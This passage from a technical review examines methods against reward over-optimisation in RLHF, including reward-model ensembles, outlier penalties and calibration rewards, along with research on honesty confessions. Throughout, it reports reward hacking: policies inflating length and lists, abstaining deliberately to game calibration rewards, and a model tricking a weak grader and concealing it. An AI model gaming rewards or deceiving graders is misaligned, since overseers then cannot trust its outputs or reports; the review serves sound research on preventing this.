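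Their formula also sets a much harsher penalty than experiments have used. At the usual KL weights of 0.01 to 0.1, λ would be between 5 and 50, whereas 0.5 worked best for best-of-n sampling in the 2023 ensemble paper. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the policy and the adversary only for simplicity, and they let a developer set the two separately.

The derivation does not show that a penalty is the right response to uncertainty, because a different assumption reverses the signs in the formula. Hahami and colleagues get this result when they treat the policy as a Bayesian inference about which answers are optimal. The answer with mean 9 and variance 4 would then be worth 11. If p were accurate, a developer who wanted the highest average reward would use the mean. The practical case for a penalty is that p is only an estimate and that training favours answers whose scores are too high.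 Hahami and colleagues do not test any of this by training a policy, so the evidence has to come from other work.

### Ensembles with simulated raters

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested all three rules with a known reward. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. The researchers trained five proxies on these labels, usually with 44 million parameters each. The proxies differed only in the starting values of their output layers and the order of their training data. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters. For comparison, the researchers optimised against each proxy alone and averaged the results.

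In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average single proxy by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With the noisy labels, the gold reward still peaked and then fell under the mean rule, but not under the worst-case rule or the variance penalty.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty reduced it but did not remove it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed the rest without a noticeable loss of quality. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which significantly reduced its gold reward. This is good evidence that penalising uncertainty has a benefit beyond that of the KL penalty, since it allowed the policy to move further without harm.

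The researchers also tracked the ensemble's variance during PPO with noisy labels. It grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. A policy trained on the mean therefore moves towards answers on which the proxies disagree, and the penalty largely prevents this.

The main drawback is that the developer must train several reward models and run all of them on every answer. Using four or five models worked noticeably better than using three, with little difference between four and five. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested a version that requires less computation, a single network with three output layers. In PPO runs with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, its gold reward was similar to that of three separate networks. It needed one pass through the training data,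 while each separate network had three.

### When every member makes the same mistake

Reversing labels at random does not test an ensemble against errors that all its members share. If all five reward models overrate an answer by three points, the answer's mean score, lowest score and effective reward all rise by three points and the variance does not change, so none of the three rules would catch the error.

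Eisenstein and colleagues found such shared errors in reward models trained on human comparisons. They built ensembles of five from their 25 retrained models. In some ensembles the members came from different pretraining runs, and in others they started from the same pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning. A larger reward model then compared the selected answers with the starting policy's answers. For Reddit summaries, the ones that a single reward model chose by best-of-n sampling won 85.3% of comparisons on average. Under the mean rule, the win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining.

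So diversity among the members mattered more than the rule for combining their scores. The rules mostly differed little, though the mean was usually the best or close to it, and the worst-case rule did less well than the others. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the worst-case rule performs poorly when an ensemble is small or its members are too alike, because it discards every score but the lowest. The most useful ensemble also took the most compute, since it required pretraining five language models from scratch.

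Even these ensembles did not prevent over-optimisation during RLHF. In the helpfulness comparisons, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, but after the policy was trained against the ensemble, about half of its answers were. Summaries became twice as long, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. When the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out more numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. Policies trained on any single member of the ensemble showed the same changes.

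This is probably because reward models disagree most on answers that are hard for them to rank. On answers far from the training data, they may all extend the same pattern, such as "longer is better", and give scores that are more similar than they should be. This seriously limits disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, because policy training moves towards those answers. The single network with three output layers could be even more vulnerable, since its three reward models share nearly all their parameters.

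The larger reward model that judged the policies was trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble. PaLM 2, a separate language model, detected more over-optimisation than this reward model did, so the measured benefit of an ensemble can also depend on whether the judge makes the same mistakes as the ensemble.

### Penalising unusual answers

An alternative that does not depend on disagreement is to measure how unusual an answer is. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model called InfoRM to compress each answer into a short list of numbers, keeping what helps to predict the raters' choices and discarding as much as possible of the rest. They record the average m and covariance S of these numbers for answers from the supervised fine-tuned model that RLHF starts from. A new answer with numbers s then has the Mahalanobis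 distance

D = √((s − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (s − m)).

This distance counts a change more heavily in directions where the original answers vary little. If one number has a standard deviation of 2 and an unrelated one has a standard deviation of 0.5, a shift of 2 in the first alone gives a distance of 1, while the same shift in the second alone gives a distance of 4. During reinforcement learning, the researchers subtract a multiple of D from the reward. They also track the share of answers too far out to be plausible under the original distribution, and propose stopping training when that share rises sharply.

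Across four language models and fifteen datasets, answers that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking were usually outliers in this space. The labels covered excessive caution, replies that missed the point, and verbose or repetitive text. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's internal representation did not reliably match the labels.

GPT-4 also judged the final policies. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that Llama 2 7B, trained with both InfoRM and the distance penalty, won and lost. The rest were ties.

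| Opponent | Helpfulness prompts: won / lost | Harmlessness prompts: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 59.8 / 10.9 | 65.8 / 6.4 |
| Standard reward model with KL penalty | 66.3 / 9.6 | 42.8 / 16.1 |
| Ensemble, worst case | 45.5 / 16.7 | 51.3 / 14.9 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 50.3 / 15.9 | 56.5 / 10.8 |
| InfoRM without distance penalty | 28.2 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 16.3 |

Miao and colleagues' method beat every opponent, and it needs only one reward model. The last row shows that most of the gain on helpfulness came from InfoRM itself, while the distance penalty mattered more on harmlessness. On harmlessness, InfoRM alone could do worse than the standard reward model with a simple KL penalty. With Qwen2.5-7B, it won 29.7% of those comparisons and lost 37.8%.

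The comparison with ensembles may be too favourable to the new method. Only the standard reward model and InfoRM appear both with and without a KL penalty, so the ensembles apparently ran without the small KL penalty they had needed in the 2023 experiments. The results also give little support to pessimism as such, because on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B the ensemble that averaged its scores did better against the new method than the worst-case or variance-penalty ensembles.

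Another weakness is that GPT-4 supplied both the hacking labels and the win rates, so any preference it has could affect both. The distance penalty lowers the share of outliers during training, but this isn't independent evidence that it reduces hacking, because the policy was trained to keep that same distance small. Like the KL penalty, the distance penalty can discourage good answers that are new and miss bad ones that are familiar. Its advantage is that it ignores differences in wording that don't affect raters' choices, so the policy can change more freely.

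### Giving uncertain scores less influence

Pan and colleagues use their intervals to change how much the policy learns from each answer. In GRPO, this influence is called the answer's advantage. It is calculated by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. One very high score can therefore distort the advantages of the whole group. In their example, a prompt asks for a brief, practical tip. A concise answer scores 8, a long and repetitive one scores 20, and the group of four averages 9. The concise answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the long one gets +1.66, so training discourages the concise answer even though it is better.

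Their method treats the width of an answer's interval as noise in its score. It subtracts the average noise from the group's variance to estimate the real variation in quality, v, and then sets the advantage to

[v / (v + noise variance)] · (r − group average) / √v.

A wide interval makes the first factor small. Unlike a variance penalty, this reduces the influence of an uncertain answer whether its score is high or low.

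Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the long answer and 1 for each of the others. The long answer's advantage then falls from 1.66 to about 0.40, as intended. But the concise answer's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to about −0.22, because the group average still includes the inflated score. The method would protect good answers better if it also gave uncertain scores less weight in the average.

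Pan and colleagues used three datasets of rated answers to test how well the intervals identify reliable scores. For each method, they selected the half of the test answers with the least uncertain scores and measured how well those scores predicted the ratings. On the HelpSteer dataset, the scores explained 54% of the variance in ratings with the new method, 53% with the next best method, 40% with an ensemble and 36% with a random half. The new method also came first on the other two datasets. Because both the scores and the selected half differed between methods, a higher figure could reflect better scores, better estimates of uncertainty or both.

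Pan and colleagues claim in the abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but their experiments only test how well it predicts ratings. The experiments include no reinforcement learning, and broader tests of the method's effect on RLHF are left to future work. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that the intervals may become unreliable if the policy's answers move far from the calibration data. A developer would need the intervals most in that situation. The method takes little extra computation to run, since one reward model supplies both the score and the interval, but calibration uses up 20% of the training data.

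### Asking a stronger judge

Lowering an uncertain reward does not show what the right score is, so a developer could instead seek a better judgement. Hahami and colleagues cite work by Xu and colleagues (2026) that uses the reward model's uncertainty to decide which cases to send to a stronger language model.

The potential saving is large. If the stronger judge costs 100 times as much per answer as the reward model and receives 5% of the answers, the average cost is 6 times that of the reward model alone, compared with 100 times if the judge receives every answer. A trial shows that the uncertainty estimate is useful only if using it to choose answers for the judge works better than choosing the same number at random, because extra judgements from a better model would probably help however the developer chose them.

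Routing suits uncertainty that comes from missing data. Where raters are divided, a stronger judge can only replace their disagreement with its own preference. Routing also misses errors that the whole ensemble shares. If every member overrated long answers in the same way, the scores would have low variance and those answers would never reach the judge. Sending the judge a few confident cases as well would give the developer a chance to discover such errors.

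### What the penalties do to the policy's confidence

The ensemble, outlier and interval experiments measured gold rewards, win rates and errors in predicted ratings. None reports whether the trained policy's own confidence matched its accuracy. Miao and colleagues used TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, but only to check how often the reward model picked the correct answer. InfoRM raised that rate from 41% to 47% for Llama 2 7B.

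There is little reason to expect these methods to fix calibration as a side effect. A penalty changes only the rewards, and a small KL weight, β, still turns modest differences in reward into large differences in probability. Suppose the developer subtracts half the variance, so the two answers from the earlier example score 7 and 7.75, and then trains with β = 0.1. If the reference model finds the answers equally likely, the optimal policy gives the second one about 1,800 times as often as the first. The policy would be just as certain if the second answer had only a 60% chance of being correct.

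## Trials that reward accurate self-assessment

Penalising uncertain rewards does not train the policy's own confidence. Making that confidence more accurate requires a training signal that depends on both the model's answers and how accurately it assesses them. Most trials of such signals use questions with known answers, which are rare in ordinary preference data.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

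Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess with a 5% chance of being correct is worth 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in 2025, and again in a 2026 *Nature* paper, that this encourages models to guess and so to hallucinate. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, describe the alternative that Kalai and colleagues proposed. The grader announces a threshold t, then gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect

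p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points for giving it, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right is then worth −0.6 on average, so the model does better to abstain.

With one threshold t, a developer learns only whether the model's confidence is above or below t. The developer can learn more by asking for a confidence score c and grading the model as if it had taken the quiz at every threshold, answering when t is below c and abstaining otherwise. Tan and colleagues prove that the model can't score better on average than by reporting its true confidence, whatever non-negative weights the developer gives the thresholds. With a weight of 2(1 − t), a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² in total and a wrong one earns −c².

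### A Brier penalty on stated confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, arrived at the same reward by subtracting a Brier penalty from the usual correctness reward. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model reasons about a question, answers it, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence c. The reward is

R = a − (c − a)²,

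where a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)².

If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, the average reward is 0.36 when the model states 60% confidence and 0.20 when it states 100%. With a reward for correctness alone, the average would be 0.60 whatever confidence the model stated.

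Damani and colleagues prove that the expected reward for any answer is highest when the stated confidence equals the answer's true probability of being right, and that among answers with honest confidence, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected reward. In the rearranged formula, the term (c − p)² disappears only when c equals p, and the remaining p² grows with p. So at the optimum, calibration does not reduce accuracy.

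They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. In two-thirds of the examples, they removed one or both paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They also tested the trained models on six other sets of questions about trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
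|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, answer probabilities | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

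The model trained only for correctness seems to have given nearly full confidence to every answer, since its accuracy and calibration error add up to about 1 and its AUROC is at chance. But on HotpotQA, its answer probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did. RLCR's main advantage there was calibration, and rescaling the answer probabilities might have achieved much of that without retraining.

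The results on the other six sets are stronger evidence for a second signal. RLCR had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the answer probabilities and 0.58 for a second full-size model trained to predict whether answers were correct. Rescaling could not have produced this gain. But RLCR's calibration error of 0.21 is still large, and its confidence in mutually exclusive answers tended to add up to more than 100% on new kinds of question, though the total was close to 100% on HotpotQA.

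Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from the extra reasoning about uncertainty. On HotpotQA, when the correctness-trained model was asked to analyse its uncertainty first, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

RLCR was less impressive when the researchers trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. On mathematics tests, its AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.78 for the separate classifier, and the two had the same calibration error. A short round of supervised training on 500 written analyses of uncertainty, before RLCR, raised its AUROC to 0.78. But it also lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%, below the starting model's 47.8%.

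### Rewards that pay for wrong answers

RLCR's reward can favor deliberately wrong answers if the Brier penalty is weighted too heavily relative to the correctness reward. With the penalty alone, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right earns −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0 because its confidence is perfectly accurate. Restoring the correctness reward removes this incentive, but doubling the penalty brings part of it back. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right then earns −0.12 on average, still less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

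Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking, and they derive the conditions for ruling it out. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer given with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Both must change smoothly with c, and there must be a function h such that

f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c = h(c), with h(c) ≤ 0 for every c between 0 and 1,

where f′ and g′ are the rates at which the rewards change as c rises. Finally, f must be at least as large as g when c is close to zero.

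The equation ensures that a small change from an honest claim brings no gain. The limit on h ensures that greater confidence never lowers the reward for a correct answer or raises it for a wrong one. The last condition ensures that a model that states its confidence honestly never receives less reward on average for being right more often. Its average reward changes at a rate of f(c) − g(c) as its chance of being right increases, and this difference never becomes negative if f is at least g at zero confidence. RLCR satisfies all three conditions. Doubling the Brier penalty breaks the last one, because a correct answer given with zero confidence then receives −1 and a wrong one receives 0.

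The researchers tested these predictions by training small models with different rewards. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on two sets of math problems and on a version of HotpotQA with relevant sources removed from the hard questions.

| Reward | Meets the conditions | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, hard | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Yes | 62.7% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 41.9% |
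| RLCR | Yes | 63.2% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
| Correctness with double Brier penalty | No | 53.0% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Correctness with logarithmic penalty | No | 20.2% | 2.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| Brier penalty only | No | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The double penalty cut accuracy on HotpotQA by about 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. This fits the theory, which predicts that models will give up on questions where their chance of being right is below 50%. Some replies late in training were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A user might welcome that reply to a question the model can't answer, but the model gave up on many questions it could have answered.

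The same reward did almost no damage on BigMath but destroyed accuracy on DeepMath. A developer who tested it only on BigMath would have missed the problem. Calibration error would not reveal it either, because a model that answers every question wrongly and reports zero confidence is perfectly calibrated.

Meeting the conditions does not guarantee good training. Another reward, with f(c) = c and g(c) = c + log(1 − c), satisfies them, yet accuracy on easy DeepMath problems was 33% with this reward, compared with 53% with the correctness reward alone. The conditions determine which behaviour gets the highest reward, but training may not find that behaviour. Rewards with the same honest optimum also left models with different biases. Models were generally less overconfident when the reward penalised overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, although this difference in penalties should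 not matter at the exact optimum.

### Separate signals for the answer and the confidence

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward slows learning even if the two goals agree at the optimum. Ma, Wen and colleagues consider an overconfident model whose more confident answers are more often correct. One way to lower its average confidence is to make the confident answers less likely, but this also lowers accuracy. They prove that, under these assumptions, the gradients for accuracy and calibration point partly in opposite directions.

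Their proof treats confidence as a fixed property of each complete response. But a model that states its confidence after answering can keep the answer and change only its stated confidence. The proof therefore identifies a conflict that can occur during training, but it does not contradict the RLCR theorem. Their method tries to prevent this conflict by applying different rewards to different parts of the response.

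In this method, called DCPO, the model first reasons and answers, then writes its confidence after a separating marker. The reward for correctness affects only the words before the marker, and the reward for confidence affects only what follows it. The confidence reward is

−|c − target|, where target = λ · (share correct in the group) + (1 − λ) · a.

The group consists of several answers to the same question, a is 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and λ sets the balance between a and the group average. If five of eight answers are right and λ is 0.5, the target is about 0.81 for a right answer and 0.31 for a wrong one. The group average reduces noise, and including each answer's own result gives the model a reason to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

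Tan and colleagues point out that this reward is not a proper scoring rule. In the example, a model that could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones would minimise its average error by claiming 81% confidence every time, although it was right only 62.5% of the time. The separation of gradients is therefore sounder in theory than the confidence reward the researchers combined with it.

On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 60.8% accuracy with DCPO and 56.5% with RLCR. The calibration errors were similar, at 0.128 and 0.139. Ma and colleagues conclude that RLCR sacrifices accuracy, whereas Damani and colleagues had found almost no loss with Qwen2.5-7B.

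Part of this disagreement comes from the baseline. A model trained with ordinary GRPO averaged 60.4% accuracy when the researchers took its confidence from token probabilities, but 57.4% when they asked it to state a confidence. RLCR, which also requires a stated confidence, came within a point of 57.4%. It did better than the stated-confidence baseline on three of the five benchmarks and worse on the two sets of problems from AIME, a US high-school math competition.

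The programming results support Ma and colleagues' conclusion more strongly. RLCR solved fewer problems than GRPO on all three benchmarks (26.7% against 32.0% on one of them), while DCPO roughly matched GRPO overall. An ablation also supports separating the gradients. When the researchers applied DCPO's rewards without doing so, average accuracy on mathematics fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and calibration error doubled from 0.128 to 0.258.

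### Learning to predict its own performance

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) use a method called RLMF to train a model to state its confidence and to predict how well it has stated that confidence.

The model writes a group of responses to each question and gives every sentence a confidence score. The researchers estimate the model's underlying confidence in a sentence from how consistently its sampled responses agree. They count a stated score as faithful if it is close enough to this estimate. Let F be the share of faithful scores in a response. The model then predicts F, and the accuracy of its prediction F̂ is

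Z = 1 − (F̂ − F)².

Z changes how strongly training reinforces the response. The researchers split GRPO's learning signal into one part for faithfulness and another for everything else, including correctness, calibration against correctness, and format. They multiply the faithfulness part by 1 + Z only if the response is more faithful than its group's average.

Suppose three of a response's four scores are faithful, so F is 0.75, and its faithfulness reward is 0.2 above average. If the model predicts 0.95, Z is 0.96 and the signal grows from 0.2 to 0.39. If it predicts 0.25, Z is 0.75 and the signal still grows to 0.35. A response with above-average faithfulness therefore gets most of the increase even if the model predicts its performance badly. Comparing RLMF with training that lacks the multiplier cannot separate the benefit of better predictions from the benefit of giving faithfulness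 more weight.

The target is for the model's stated confidence to match how consistently it gives the same answer, whether or not that answer is true. A model that always wrongly dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1859 would be perfectly faithful if it claimed 100% confidence. A policy could also become more faithful by making its answers more uniform until they matched its high confidence. The separate rewards for correctness and factual calibration limit this risk, but the prediction that sets Z tests neither.

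Liu and colleagues report that RLMF improves on standard reinforcement learning by "up to 63%". This is the relative increase in one model's average score on cMFG*, a measure of faithfulness from 0 to 1 introduced in the same paper. That model, Qwen3-8B, averaged 0.54 over ten question sets before training, 0.51 after standard reinforcement learning and 0.83 after RLMF. For Llama 3.1 8B, the score rose from 0.77 to 0.84, a gain of 9%.

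The larger figure partly reflects how poorly standard training generalised. On PopQA, the trivia questions used for training, Qwen3-8B scored 0.75 with standard training and 0.85 with RLMF. On one of the other sets, it scored 0.20 and 0.82. RLMF transferred substantially better, but the 63% improvement was not in accuracy or in calibration against the truth. Qwen's accuracy was 59% with standard training and 57% with RLMF.

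The researchers also report a Brier score for how well the model's consistency predicts whether its answers are correct. With RLMF instead of standard training, this score improved from 0.26 to 0.19 for Qwen but worsened from 0.20 to 0.26 for Llama. A model can therefore become more faithful even as its consistency becomes a worse predictor of correctness. Faithfulness still has some value, because users would at least learn when the model's answers were inconsistent.

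RLMF's result for Qwen also depends heavily on the choice of training examples. The researchers asked each model to rate how well its expressed confidence matched its internal confidence, then trained it on the examples with the highest and lowest ratings. When they used random examples instead, Qwen's faithfulness score was 0.76 and its accuracy was only 23%.

### Confessions rewarded only for honesty

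A confidence score can indicate that an answer may be wrong, but not that the model ignored an instruction or cheated on a test. Joglekar and colleagues (2025), in OpenAI's *Training LLMs for honesty via confessions*, trained a model to report such behaviour separately. After some of its answers, the model was asked to report whether it had followed its instructions. A language model scored the report for accuracy, and this score did not affect the reward for the original answer.

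Keeping the rewards separate removes an obvious reason to conceal misconduct. Suppose a faked result earns 1 point from a weak grader. If an admission cancelled that point, the model would do better to stay silent. With separate rewards, it keeps the point and earns another for an honest report. Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare this to an "anonymous tip line". They hypothesise that it will produce maximally honest confessions, and argue that a policy is less likely to exploit a reward for honesty than an ordinary task reward. Because the rewards are separate, a confession does not by itself discourage the misconduct.

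One experiment closely matches the reliability drift that the critique describes. During training, the model learned to trick a weak grader into accepting text with the wrong number of words per line. The grader became worse at recognising these failures, but the model admitted them more often in its confessions, until it did so nearly every time. The researchers did not run the same training without rewarding confessions, so the experiment does not show how honest the confessions would have been without that reward.

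The broader tests showed a modest improvement over a model that already confessed fairly well. In these tests, the judge checked whether the confession mentioned the specific kind of misconduct being tested, which was a different question from the one used in training. This makes it less likely that the model had merely learned the training judge's preferences. But longer confessions could still have contributed to the improvement, because they give the judge more statements that might count as an admission. The researchers later said that the rate of false admissions also rose slightly on some tests.

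It is unclear whether the model became more honest or just more thorough. The researchers found no deliberate omissions in the faulty confessions they examined, either before or after training, so there may have been little dishonesty to remove. A harder test would start with a model that conceals its misconduct even when asked to confess.

Experiments at Anthropic by a different group, also Wang and colleagues, came closer to that test. Training on honest self-reports raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52% across five new settings, three of which used models deliberately trained to lie. Training the model to be honest in a separate section of its response worked no better than training it to be honest in general and adding the section afterwards. Honesty training can therefore carry over to new lies, but these results give little support to the idea that it works because of the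 separate section.

### A loop that reduces learning from distrusted feedback

Confidence scores and confessions assess the model's output. The Monitor-Trust-Regulator proposal uses a trust weight to reduce learning from feedback that seems unreliable, which makes it second-order in the control-loop sense.

Zhang and colleagues study a setting where each piece of feedback is either faithful or systematically misleading, and the learner never sees which. A misleading item can look exactly like a rare but truthful one, and the learner's current beliefs affect what data it collects next. The researchers claim that in some of these cases, an algorithm using only immediate signals, such as the current reward or error, can settle stably on false beliefs. They give an intuition for this rather than a full proof. Unlike random noise, which makes feedback vary without biasing it, systematically misleading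 feedback can be consistent, so a learner that only guards against large fluctuations may accept it.

The proposed remedy is to look for evidence in how learning unfolds over time. In the reinforcement-learning version, the monitor tracks how consistent the policy's preferred actions are, how much its uncertainty fluctuates, and how fast the policy shifts. An automatic clustering method then estimates how likely each experience is to belong to a stable pattern, and this estimate becomes the trust weight.

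The loop can help only if bad feedback leaves a recognisable pattern. A learner's internal state depends on its starting point, its random choices and the feedback it has received. If truthful and misleading feedback were identical throughout training, the internal state would be identical too, and so would the trust weight. A misconception that most raters share could produce very consistent feedback that receives a high trust weight.

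The main tests used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. When the researchers replaced 30% of the rewards with random values, the average return was 805 with ordinary PPO and 854 with the trust weights. The standard deviations were 137 and 103 across five seeds, so this is weak evidence that the trust weights raise the average. The worst result improved more clearly, from 383 to 634. When rewards were corrupted only in certain states, the average return rose from 1,054 to 1,914.

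Zhang and colleagues also trained a small classifier with ten categories on misleading labels for the first 6,000 of 20,000 steps. Examples of "3" had the label "8", for instance, and examples of "5" had the label "6". After the labels became correct, the classifier reached about 98% accuracy, but its predictive uncertainty remained low. The researchers interpret the low uncertainty as a lasting distortion caused by the early labels. However, one would also expect low uncertainty from a classifier that is right 98% of the time, so the result does not establish such a distortion. In this experiment, the researchers only monitored learning and did not use trust to change it.

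None of the tests involved RLHF or a language model, and the researchers list large models as future work. The reinforcement-learning results show that a trust weight can help with some kinds of corruption, but not that it could detect raters who consistently prefer agreement or cannot see what a policy has done.

### When no one can check the answer

RLCR and DCPO need a reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. A program can compare a date or a number with a stored answer, but it can't do this for most advice, summaries or arguments. If human approval is used as the label instead, the model's confidence becomes an estimate of how likely raters are to approve. Suppose raters approve 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, about the rate Wen and colleagues found for a group of wrong answers after training. If an answer has a 50% chance of being correct, raters will approve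 it 80% of the time, and a Brier penalty based on approval would teach the model to claim 80% confidence in that answer.

The policy could also make its claims look better calibrated by becoming more persuasive, because higher approval would justify higher confidence. PPO-M and PPO-C have a similar weakness. A reward for accurate self-assessment therefore doesn't avoid the original reward's misspecification if both rely on the same judgements.

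An automatic checker can make related mistakes. If it rejects a correct answer because of how the answer is worded, a proper scoring rule teaches the model to predict that rejection. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may affect the confidence their models learn. They also note that their conditions apply only when every answer is completely right or completely wrong, so answers that deserve partial credit need a different reward.

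### Self-knowledge on new questions

The gains would be more useful if a model could learn self-assessment on checkable questions and apply it elsewhere. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) tested this with trivia. They asked a model a question in one conversation and asked whether it knew the answer in a separate one. The model earned 2 points if it said "yes" and had answered correctly, 0 if it said "yes" and had answered wrongly, and 1 if it said "no", whatever its answer. The researchers made many slightly altered copies of the model, scored each one and moved the model's parameters towards those of the better copies.

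If the reward had depended only on whether self-reports matched answers, a model would have earned it by answering wrongly and saying "no" every time. The extra credit for correctness removes that advantage, but it does not always reward effort. A model with less than a 50% chance of being right does best by saying "no", which earns 1 point whether or not it tries to answer correctly.

Park and colleagues measured sensitivity with a type-2 version of d′, which compares how often the model outputs "yes" for questions it answers correctly with how often it does so for questions it gets wrong. A score of zero means the two rates are equal. After training, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell slightly, from 42.9% to 41.9%, so better trivia performance cannot explain the gain. Qwen2.5-3B's score rose from 0.29 to 1.02. GPT-5.2 scored 0.94 without this training.

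The improvement reportedly carried over to other datasets, to languages other than English and to invented facts the models had learned beforehand. This suggests that the models learned something broader than which trivia topics are difficult. However, the questions still had definite answers, and judging whether you know an answer is simpler than judging whether a long piece of advice is sound.

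How well RLCR transferred to other tasks depended on what the model had trained on. On question sets outside the training task, the model's AUROC averaged 0.68 after training on HotpotQA and 0.60 after training on mathematics. The two averages cover partly different sets, so they are not a controlled comparison, but neither is evidence that a model can learn self-assessment on one subject and apply it reliably to all others.
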